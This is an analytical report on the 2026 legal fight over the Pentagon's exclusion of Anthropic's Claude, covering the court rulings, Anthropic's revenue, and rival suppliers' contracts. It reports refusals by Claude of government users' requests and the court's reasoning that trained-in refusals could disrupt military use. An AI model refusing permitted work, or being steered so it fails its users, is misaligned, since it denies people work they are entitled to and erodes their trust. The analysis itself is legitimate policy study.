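Under the majority's definition, the Pentagon had to show a risk that Anthropic would control Claude in a way that denied or disrupted the military's use of it, but not that Anthropic meant any harm. The majority started from the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model itself. For example, Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

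The majority then found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed. Katsas and Rao considered this ample support for the exclusion.

The risk also recurs with each version of Claude. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like conventional software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one, and that training shapes the model's behaviour again. An "all lawful uses" clause would settle what the Pentagon was allowed to ask of Claude, but could not guarantee that the next version would comply.

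This reasoning depends on restrictions trained into the model, but the two red lines in dispute were contract terms. The refusals in Lin's record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on the commercial version of Claude. They are some evidence that a trained-in restriction can hinder a government user, but little evidence that Claude Gov would have failed in combat, particularly since the Pentagon tests each model before approving it.

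The majority's definition of manipulation also covers every major AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The statute does require the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are unavailable. But Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the danger of an over-restricted model failing in battle against the danger of an unrestricted one choosing the wrong targets. Judges who defer that much are unlikely to examine the secretary's other findings very strictly.

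Henderson thought both definitions were linguistically possible and chose between them by context. In Section 4713, the words "otherwise manipulate" follow sabotage, the malicious introduction of unwanted functions and the extraction of data, so she argued that they should cover conduct of the same kind. She also argued that Congress had passed the law in response to calls from the intelligence community, with a different scenario in mind. In her view, an exclusion on this scale required the court to apply the definition rigorously. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

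The older statute, Section 3252, refers to "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" instead, and a defender of the majority can argue that it meant the new law to cover more. Henderson's side can reply that Congress kept sabotage and malice in the list, which would be odd if "manipulate" covered even turning a doorknob. Her reading seems better, because the more specific words add almost nothing under the majority's.

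### The D.C. Circuit's finding on cause

To win a retaliation claim in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had shown the first two, but he rejected the claim because he saw "no causal connection" between them. His argument was mostly a timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length.

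Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. The Pentagon signed the July 2025 agreement and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. It acted only after Anthropic rejected the clause. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential.

Hegseth's post, with its complaints of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling", did not change his mind. He wrote that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official acted lawfully. He also thought the post was in substance about the refusal, because Hegseth had complained about how Anthropic did business, repeated his demand for unrestricted lawful access, and accused the company of seeking a veto. Lin had quoted the same post as proof of the opposite.

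Anthropic's complaint about notice failed too. Section 4713 allows the secretary to act first and notify the supplier afterwards if he finds an urgent national security need. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given the company a fair chance to object. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March, a day after Hegseth made the determination.

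In the San Francisco case, Lin had found no urgency that could excuse the lack of warning. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's own ruling of 18 August in favour of the Chinese company Hesai, which held that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence before labelling a company a security risk, unless it can show a particular need for haste. Such a need is hard to see here, because the Pentagon planned to phase out Claude over six months. If the military could safely use Claude until the autumn, it could probably have given Anthropic a week to answer the allegations.

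### Comparing the two findings

Both courts relied on the two years in which the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's conduct. Lin argued that the restrictions could not have provoked the sanctions because the Pentagon had accepted them since 2024. Katsas made the same argument about Anthropic's advocacy. Each argument is sound within its limits, but neither shows whether the restrictions or the advocacy provoked the Pentagon in February 2026. By then the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop the restrictions, Anthropic had refused, and newspapers were reporting the dispute. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal and a public criticism, so its timing doesn't show which of the two provoked the sanctions.

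The courts also considered different speech. Katsas considered Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and its "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology", while Lin considered the company's decision to air the contract dispute in public. Katsas's timeline is convincing evidence that years of essays and interviews did not cause the exclusion. It is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon would have reacted the same way to a refusal sent privately by email, and Katsas does not compare public and private refusals in the parts of his retaliation analysis that Reason excerpted.

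The two courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial factor, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic had to prove causation. If speech and refusal both contributed, judges applying these rules could reach opposite results on identical evidence, because any remaining doubt would count against the side with the burden.

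The best evidence for the refusal explanation is the ultimatum, which Hegseth delivered in a private meeting two days before Amodei's statement. Anthropic could have met his condition by accepting the clause, but not by staying silent after 24 February. Weeks of press coverage may still have made him less patient. The best evidence for the publicity explanation is that Michael complained about the press and that nobody had called Anthropic a security risk until reporters were covering the talks.

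Both findings could be true, each of a different sanction. The Section 4713 exclusion fits Anthropic's refusal fairly well, because it kept Claude, and any conditions attached to it, out of the Pentagon's purchases and its contractors' work for the department. Refusing a Pentagon clause cannot explain the ban on civilian agencies' use of Claude or the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Either a wish to make an example of the company or political hostility can explain both bans. Lin had little reason to distinguish between those motives, since the First Amendment protects a company's politics as well as its press statements.

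The Section 3252 designation is harder to divide up in this way. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the Section 4713 determination, after the same ultimatum, so he is unlikely to have punished speech with one and a refusal with the other. Lin is more convincing on whether speech played any part, because Katsas's finding of "no causal connection" is hard to reconcile with Michael's written complaint about the press. Katsas could more easily have defended a narrower finding that the refusal would have been enough without the speech.

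That narrower finding is probably right. Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon work for the refusal alone, and quite possibly received one of the designations. Publicity and the administration's existing dislike of the company probably explain why the sanctions reached so far beyond the Pentagon and why Hegseth announced them before his staff had written the reasons.

### What the rulings mean for a company that refuses quietly

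If Lin is right about the motive, a developer that turned down the same demand in a private email should do better than Anthropic did. The Pentagon might drop the clause or buy from someone else without calling the company a danger to the country. If officials punished the company anyway, it would still have a First Amendment claim, because Lin treated private explanations of the red lines as protected speech. But it would struggle to prove that claim. Anthropic had two furious posts by senior officials and a memorandum complaining about the press, and a company that had stayed out of the news would probably have no such evidence.

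If Katsas is right, the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that refuses a term it considers essential, whether the supplier refuses privately or publicly. The government's lawyers similarly argued before Lin that the department would have assessed the same risk without any public statements. They had an obvious legal reason to say so, but they also put other suppliers on notice that keeping quiet would not protect them.

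The two findings have different implications for whether a company that has already decided to refuse should speak publicly. If the Pentagon punishes refusal, publicity adds little to the penalty and brings any available public support. If it punishes publicity, speaking out makes the penalty worse but also creates the best evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic won an injunction within a month of the posts and a final ruling after six months. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might not have survived until the injunction.

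Signing the clause may not be a complete defence either. A developer could accept "all lawful uses" and still train its model to refuse some lawful requests, and under the majority's definition of "manipulate" that training could support an exclusion. The D.C. Circuit's view matters more for future disputes than Lin's because it is the only court that hears challenges under Section 4713. Its reading governs every such exclusion until the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. Lin's decision protects Anthropic, but other judges need not follow a trial court's ruling. A future secretary of war who wants to exclude an uncooperative supplier would therefore probably have a better chance in court by using Section 4713 and saying little about it on social media.

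### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, before the full D.C. Circuit instead of a three-judge panel. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued that the court would probably grant the request, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. Fifteen outside groups backed Anthropic before the panel, including 149 former judges, retired military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google, while Thayer filed the only brief for the government.

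If the full court takes the case, it could rule for Anthropic on Henderson's grounds without deciding why Hegseth acted. That would remove the exclusion and leave the question of motive to other courts, possibly the Ninth Circuit, where the government appealed Lin's March injunction. Both sides asked the judges there to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. As of late November the D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear the case.

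## Customers and revenue at Anthropic after the sanctions

In March 2026 Anthropic told Judge Lin's court that the sanctions could cost it billions of dollars that year. By November its sales had grown severalfold and it had completed a record stock market listing. The forecast may still have been sound, because Lin suspended most of the sanctions within a month and Anthropic's growth was fast enough to hide a loss of several billion dollars.

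### The losses Anthropic reported to the court

Anthropic's executives described the early damage in sworn statements supporting the request for an injunction. Defence contractors had begun to review their use of Claude, and many were looking to end it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the government did not dispute this. More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic about the sanctions to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Investors raised similar concerns.

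The sanctions also hurt business unrelated to weapons or surveillance. One partner, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that the sanctions had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members did not know how to handle products that already contained work done with Claude, and some had to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts.

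These customers were mostly reacting to the government. They asked about the consequences of being associated with Anthropic, and nothing in the court's account suggests that any of them wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In this case, Anthropic lost customers more because of state retaliation than because of the red lines themselves.

Anthropic forecast that if the sanctions took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It put the total damage to its 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". At a hearing that month, the company's lawyer said the chief financial officer's estimate ran from hundreds of millions to billions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. The lawyer also asked the government to promise no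 further retaliation before the next hearing, but a Justice Department lawyer replied, "I'm not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue."

Anthropic had a reason to forecast high losses, because a company seeking an injunction has to show that it faces serious harm. But the trade associations described similar disruption among their own members, and the partner working for the Food and Drug Administration did switch.

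### The contract and the ban on contractors

The forecast seems far too large compared with the contract that started the dispute. The Pentagon's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. That is at most about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which was about $14 billion in February 2026, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

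Anthropic was also growing quickly. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts annualised revenue at roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. An increase of $5 billion in about two months is more than $80 million a day, so ordinary growth would have replaced the Pentagon's money in a day or two. All government contracts together brought in less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

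Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened far more, because it also covered military suppliers' civilian dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and both resell Claude. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through their platforms, according to 龙's article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which is based on a confidential copy of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters obtained. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of annual revenue.

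The table applies those shares to the $14 billion of February 2026. It takes "multiple billions" to mean $2 billion, the lowest natural reading.

| What Anthropic stood to lose | Revenue per year | Share of February's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | At most $0.1 billion | 0.7% |
| One of the two 12% customers, if it was a defence contractor | $1.7 billion | 12% |
| Anthropic's own forecast for 2026, at its lowest | $2 billion | 14% |
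| All sales through Amazon and Google | $6.6 billion | 47% |

Losing the Amazon and Google sales would have cost Anthropic about 66 times as much per year as losing the Pentagon agreement. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Anthropic would have kept some of the $6.6 billion, since customers with no military work could have bought Claude directly. But the figure leaves out sales to defence contractors that already bought directly.

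The ban threatened Anthropic's computing supply as well as its revenue, because Amazon and Google provide much of the computing power that Claude runs on. If both had followed the ban strictly, Anthropic might have struggled to serve even customers that had never dealt with the military.

Anthropic's finances made a sudden loss of customers especially dangerous. Most of its large customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, but Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power years in advance. Those promises passed $417 billion in early 2026 (龙), or about 30 times the company's annualised revenue in February. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they would put great pressure on margins if demand slowed.

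The ban turned out to have no legal basis, but a customer free to leave at any time can switch to another model as soon as it thinks officials might enforce the ban. An unlawful threat can therefore do lasting damage before a judge strikes it down.

In the earlier bargaining model, the value of the contract to Anthropic (*V*) was very small and the penalty for refusing (*P*) was very large. The Pentagon had little hope of buying Anthropic's consent with $100 million a year. The threat to the company's other business was more likely to make it drop its red lines.

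### Growth after the blacklisting

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Annualised revenue reached $47 billion by late May and passed $65 billion in July. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

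In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) put third-quarter revenue growth at about 45% over the second quarter. Working backwards gives revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the blacklisting, was therefore about two and a half times that of the first.

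These totals are somewhat high because Anthropic counts the full price of Claude sold through cloud platforms as revenue, including the roughly 16 cents per dollar that the platforms keep. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions, while Anthropic says that accounting rules require it because it is the main party to the sale. In 2025 the platforms kept about $351 million of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue. Deducting that would lower revenue by about 8%, which makes little difference to growth on this scale.

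The Claude app also rose in the download rankings after the blacklisting, so the refusal probably won Anthropic some public support. That support is hard to turn into revenue. People who download a free app may never pay for it, and PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, estimated in June that businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

PitchBook's estimate of net revenue retention is better evidence of whether business customers left. Net revenue retention compares what existing customers spend with what they spent a year earlier, counting those who left or cut back. PitchBook estimated 140%, which would mean that Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending by 40% overall, and that any spending lost because of the sanctions was much smaller than the increases from other customers. But PitchBook made the estimate before Anthropic had published its accounts, and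 an average over all customers could hide heavy losses among defence contractors.

Other friction with customers also seems to have done little harm. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that business customers were still paying premium prices despite a backlash over Claude's cost and the restrictions on it.

### What investors paid and what Anthropic warned them about

At the end of May, three months after the blacklisting, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of about $965 billion. The company filed a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June and published the full document, known as an S-1, on 26 October.

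Anthropic listed Trump's ban and the supply chain risk designation among the risks to its business. It wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It added that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the lawsuits ended. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

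Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there proves little. SpaceX, for example, told investors that losing the goodwill of US agencies could materially hurt its business. But SpaceX called strong relationships with those agencies critical, while Anthropic gets less than 1% of its revenue from them. Anthropic was mainly concerned that official hostility would put off private customers, as it had in March.

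The word "may" is perhaps more informative. A company risks a shareholder lawsuit if it describes a loss as only possible when it has already suffered one, so seven months after the blacklisting, Anthropic's lawyers probably did not believe that it had already lost a material amount of revenue. This is weak evidence, since a loss must be large to count as material for a company earning $17 billion a quarter.

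Investors knew the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Section 4713 designation when they paid $83 a share in Anthropic's IPO, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed 17% above the IPO price while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

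Investors evidently did not expect the dispute to severely damage the company. They may have thought the red lines were good for business, or considered the dispute trivial next to the prospects of the technology. The share price fits both explanations equally well, and it could have been higher without the dispute.

### Separating the red lines from everything else

Anthropic's growth does not refute its forecast that the sanctions would leave 2026 revenue several billion dollars lower than it would otherwise have been. Annualised revenue rose by about $33 billion between February and late May, so a shortfall of $2 billion would be almost impossible to see in the totals. The forecast was also never properly tested, because it assumed that the full sanctions would stay in force and the injunction came after four weeks.

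Anthropic was also growing rapidly before the blacklisting. Its revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025, when it held the same two limits and the Pentagon was a satisfied customer. The boom began long before the refusal, so it would be a mistake to credit the refusal for it.

Later changes in revenue also had likely causes unrelated to the Pentagon. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter to stronger rivals, several Claude models that users disliked, and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept data from its Fable model.

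The Commerce Department's June restrictions on two new models may have made the February dispute look worse to customers, since this was the second time in four months that a government decision had disrupted Anthropic's business. That month, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." A customer who left in July because of that risk would have been responding to both events, so the effect of each could not be measured from sales figures.

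The benefits are at least as hard to measure. Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's conflicts with the White House, including the one over autonomous weapons, had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. If that is right, the red lines could eventually recover their cost by helping Anthropic hire better staff and build better models. But this would take years, and in the accounts the gain would look like demand for a good product.

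Anthropic could come much closer to an answer by comparing how spending changed after 27 February among customers that hold Pentagon contracts and among similar customers that do not. Both groups would have experienced the same AI boom and used the same models, so a gap would mostly reflect the sanctions. The gap would understate the damage if companies without military work had also become nervous, and the hundred or more worried customers in March suggest that some had. The comparison would measure the cost of the government's punishment, and a company that refused the same demand without being punished would have avoided most of that cost.

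## OpenAI and the other suppliers that replaced Claude

On the evening of 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth's post on X, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic had just lost its government business over what sounded like the same two limits. OpenAI was not punished, which suggests that publishing such limits is not enough to bring punishment.

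### Four days of negotiation

In mid-February, Claude was still the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI supplied models for unclassified work and had lifted their ordinary safeguards to do so. It also reported an admission that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three. xAI had already told the Pentagon that it would accept "all lawful use" at any classification level.

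xAI's deal for classified work became public on 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The Pentagon had also revived its talks with OpenAI, but a source in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) described the two sides as "not close to getting a deal". Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Executives at OpenAI and Google in fact shared some of them, according to the people who spoke to Axios.

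On 26 February Altman wrote to his staff that OpenAI had the same main red lines as Anthropic. He would seek a contract covering any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to the memo quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that the law allows. Altman's wording relied mostly on the law to set limits, and otherwise on how OpenAI delivered its models, so it was much easier to reconcile with an "any lawful use" clause.

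*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Altman told staff at a meeting the next afternoon that a deal was emerging. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own safeguards around the model and would not force the model to do a task it refused. He announced the agreement a few hours later.

### What the contract rules out

OpenAI published an excerpt of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and added new language on 2 March. It said government rules prevented it from releasing the whole text. The table compares the published language with what Anthropic had asked for.

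| | Anthropic's request | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Two prohibitions that hold even where the use is lawful | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
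| Commercially bought data | Limits on analysing data acquired in bulk | No mention | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with bought data |
| The NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies | Lawful foreign intelligence work allowed | No exclusion | No use without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No use where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

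The first text protected only "private information", so it did not rule out the use that worried Amodei most, the analysis of records that agencies buy. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, conceded that weekend that the company could not "protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". The March language explicitly covered such data.

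That concession looks surprising given Amodei's account of his own talks. In the leaked message quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused. Amodei was writing in anger, hours after the ban, but if he was right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI on 2 March something close to what it had denied Anthropic the week before. Emil Michael handled both negotiations. On the day OpenAI announced the new language, he finished the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, partly for insisting on terms that went beyond the law.

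Tracking Americans with bought data is largely lawful, so a ban on it would presumably also restrict more than the law does. Either the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of term it had treated as a risk when Anthropic proposed it, or the new language restricts much less than it seems to.

Critics mostly took the second view. Tillipman (2026) argued in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" leaves the Pentagon to decide what the prohibition covers. Anthropic had reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. The word "intentionally" is also a problem, because US agencies have long described much of their collection of Americans' data as incidental. For instance, an agency that taps an undersea cable for foreigners' messages also picks up messages from Americans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group,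 listed "deliberate" and "unconstrained" among the contract's "weasel words".

The exclusion of the NSA is probably more useful than the surveillance clause, because the exclusion depends on who uses the model and needs no definition of surveillance. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports Mulligan as saying that it also covered the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. But OpenAI published no contract wording for the exclusion, only a statement that the department had "affirmed" it, and the two sides can end it by signing another agreement.

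The weapons clause still depends entirely on existing rules. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law but did not require it to keep its weapons policy forever. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, reported that a national security lawyer was very skeptical of OpenAI's reading. The contract excerpt gives a date for the directive but not for the general permission for "all lawful purposes".

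Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) notes that repeating the law in a contract can still change the remedies available if the government breaches it. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract. Tillipman responds that a dispute process would take months or years, by which time the government would already have used the model as it wished.

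### Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI's main defence was that it did not have to rely on the wording. It delivers the models only through the cloud, with what it calls a safety stack around them. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and can block those that seem to cross a red line. OpenAI updates the classifiers itself, and staff with security clearances work alongside the government. Mulligan said that usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything". The court record in San Francisco supports her point in Anthropic's case, showing that the company could neither monitor nor enforce its limits. Tillipman (2026) suggested that OpenAI's control over deployment might constrain the Pentagon more in practice than Anthropic's clauses would have.

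OpenAI's safeguards have gaps. The company argued that its cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they need a model running on the device. The Astral Codex Ten post objected that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots do. A harder problem arises when a classifier blocks a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, but Hegseth's January strategy told officials to use models free of policies that limit lawful military uses. Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government "willing to work with us, even if our safety stack annoys them". On that account, the safeguards depend on the Pentagon wanting the models enough to tolerate them.

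The arrangement also undermines the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, which it had no technical means to do. OpenAI, which runs and updates safeguards on a live service, is much closer to having that power. If the Pentagon had mainly feared a vendor's control over its software, it should have preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's.

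### The backlash

ChatGPT users reacted quickly. Early reports cited by EFF put the rise in uninstalls at nearly 300%, and Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Without the usual daily number of uninstalls, it is hard to estimate how many customers OpenAI lost, but the rise does show that signing can also drive users away.

Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter backing Anthropic, many of them before the deal. After the deal, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao dismissed the extra contract language as "window dressing". Nolan reported that another OpenAI researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, publicly doubted that the deal was worth making, in a post that got almost half a million views. The law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) also mentions resignations but doesn't say how many.

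Altman admitted on 2 March that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He said he had been trying to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by then he had gone back to Michael to rework the contract, and that the two sides had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it.

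Public criticism therefore got OpenAI better terms from the department that had just punished Anthropic, partly for its dealings with the press. The Pentagon had reason to be flexible because it had cut off its only supplier of classified AI three days earlier, and a second failed deal would have been embarrassing.

### The other suppliers

Google agreed to "all lawful use" for classified work in late April. Its contract says that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, at least where "appropriate human oversight and control" is missing. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which relied on reporting by The Information. Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress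 stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that this makes Google's terms looser than OpenAI's, although both companies say they have the same red lines.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks, including those for top secret data. The U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, all "for lawful operational use". Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to those of OpenAI and xAI, according to Fortune (2026). For Oracle and Reflection, the phrase "lawful operational use" is the only public indication of what they signed. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had seen no meaningful details and asked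 whether the department had offered any of the eight narrower language than it had offered Anthropic.

Only some of the eight could take over Claude's work. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, which host other developers' models. OpenAI sells to the department through Amazon's cloud. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote. It was unclear in May which companies were already authorised to run on the classified networks and which were still waiting, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

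The largest known switch was in Palantir's Maven, where users had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead of Claude by September. Vincent reported Michael's claim that they liked the newer ChatGPT versions "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both, though Michael had forced the switch and so had reason to praise the replacements. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the uses it objected to, but the military got other models on terms that, as far as outsiders can tell, are mostly weaker than Anthropic's.

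A joint refusal by the AI companies might have gone differently, because in February officials did not regard Grok as a full substitute for Claude and the Pentagon needed OpenAI or Google as well. Altman expected competition to prevent a joint refusal. He told staff that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, blamed the companies, which he said had let the administration "play them off against one another".

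### Why OpenAI escaped punishment

The difference in wording largely explains which companies got contracts. Every supplier whose terms are known accepted lawful use as the general rule, and Anthropic was the only major developer to refuse it. OpenAI and Google could advertise red lines because the Pentagon kept the power to interpret them, at least on paper. This supports the refusal explanation over the publicity explanation, since the department evidently did not object to companies publishing limits that left legal judgements to the department.

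Differences in contract wording explain much less of the penalty's scale. Michael and Amodei were still close to a deal after the ban. If the department had simply preferred OpenAI's wording, it could have signed with OpenAI and let Anthropic's contract end.

Quiet bargaining does not distinguish the companies very well either. The press had Altman's memo about his red lines before he had a deal. He then published contract language, answered questions on X for hours, and called the designation of Anthropic "a very bad decision". OpenAI suffered no known penalty for this. But Altman criticised the Pentagon after agreeing to supply it, and he also said it had shown "a deep respect for safety". At the staff meeting on 27 February, one of OpenAI's national security officials blamed the breakdown with Anthropic partly on blog posts by Amodei that had upset the department. This account came from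 a rival speaking to worried employees, though it fits Michael's written complaint about the press. Officials may have objected more to public accusations than to public limits.

They also plainly disliked Amodei. Before the ban, a senior Pentagon official told Axios, "The problem with Dario is, with him, it's ideological", and Michael publicly called him a "liar" with a "God complex". Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) observed that OpenAI had stayed off the administration's bad side. Better relations could explain why Michael reopened OpenAI's contract at Altman's request within three days. Those relations probably also explain part of the difference in treatment, because the bans on civilian agencies and contractors had little to do with the disputed clause.

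Timing helped OpenAI, as it would have helped any company in its position. The Pentagon was about to lose its only classified model, which may be why it accepted a vendor-run safety stack so soon after demanding models without vendor restrictions. OpenAI was also new to classified work, so if it had walked away, the Pentagon would have lacked a new supplier, but no military system would have stopped working. Anthropic's models were already in those systems, subject to its conditions, so the government had more reason to pressure it.

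OpenAI never turned down a final demand, so its experience cannot show what the Pentagon would have done to a company it liked that refused. In her letter, Warren asked Hegseth whether talks with any other AI company had failed, and why. If one refused in private and kept selling to the government undisturbed, that would be the best evidence yet that Anthropic was punished for more than its refusal.

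## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 to 2026

Google has turned down Pentagon work on ethical grounds at least twice, publicly in 2018 and privately in February 2026. No formal punishment for either refusal has come to light. After the 2018 refusal, Google published a pledge not to build AI for weapons. It deleted the pledge almost seven years later, apparently without any demand from the government.

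### Project Maven and the staff petition

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse the huge volume of video its drones record. That September Google signed an 18-month contract to supply software that could spot vehicles and other objects in the footage. Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, described the work in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) as low-resolution object identification intended to save lives.

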